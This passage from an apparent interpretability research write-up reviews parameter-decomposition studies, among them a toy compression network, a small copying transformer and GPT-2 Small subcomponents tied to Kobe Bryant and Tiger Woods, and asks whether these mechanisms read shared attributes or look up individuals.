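None of these papers decomposes a network known to contain both attribute readers and animal lookups in the same subspace, so the predictions in the table remain untested. One toy network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* is partly similar. It compresses many sparse features into a smaller space and passes them through a matrix that leaves that space unchanged. The outer matrices act on individual features, while the middle one acts on the whole space. The method recovered the known mechanisms, but the network had no drawing parameters or lookups.

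*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an extended version of the stochastic method to a small transformer that learned to find an earlier token and repeat the one after it. The repeated token could be any of 128, but the matrix that carries its identity forward used 11 subcomponents, about five at a time, rather than one per token. This is what we would expect if the network reads shared directions, although in a copying task every token can go through the same steps.

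They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first MLP block, two subcomponents were important only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated examples. These subcomponents may look up individual people, but with only two athletes in the data, a subcomponent that reads "basketball player" would look the same as one that reads "Kobe Bryant". Christensen and Smith would have had to include other basketball players to see whether they share a subcomponent with Bryant.
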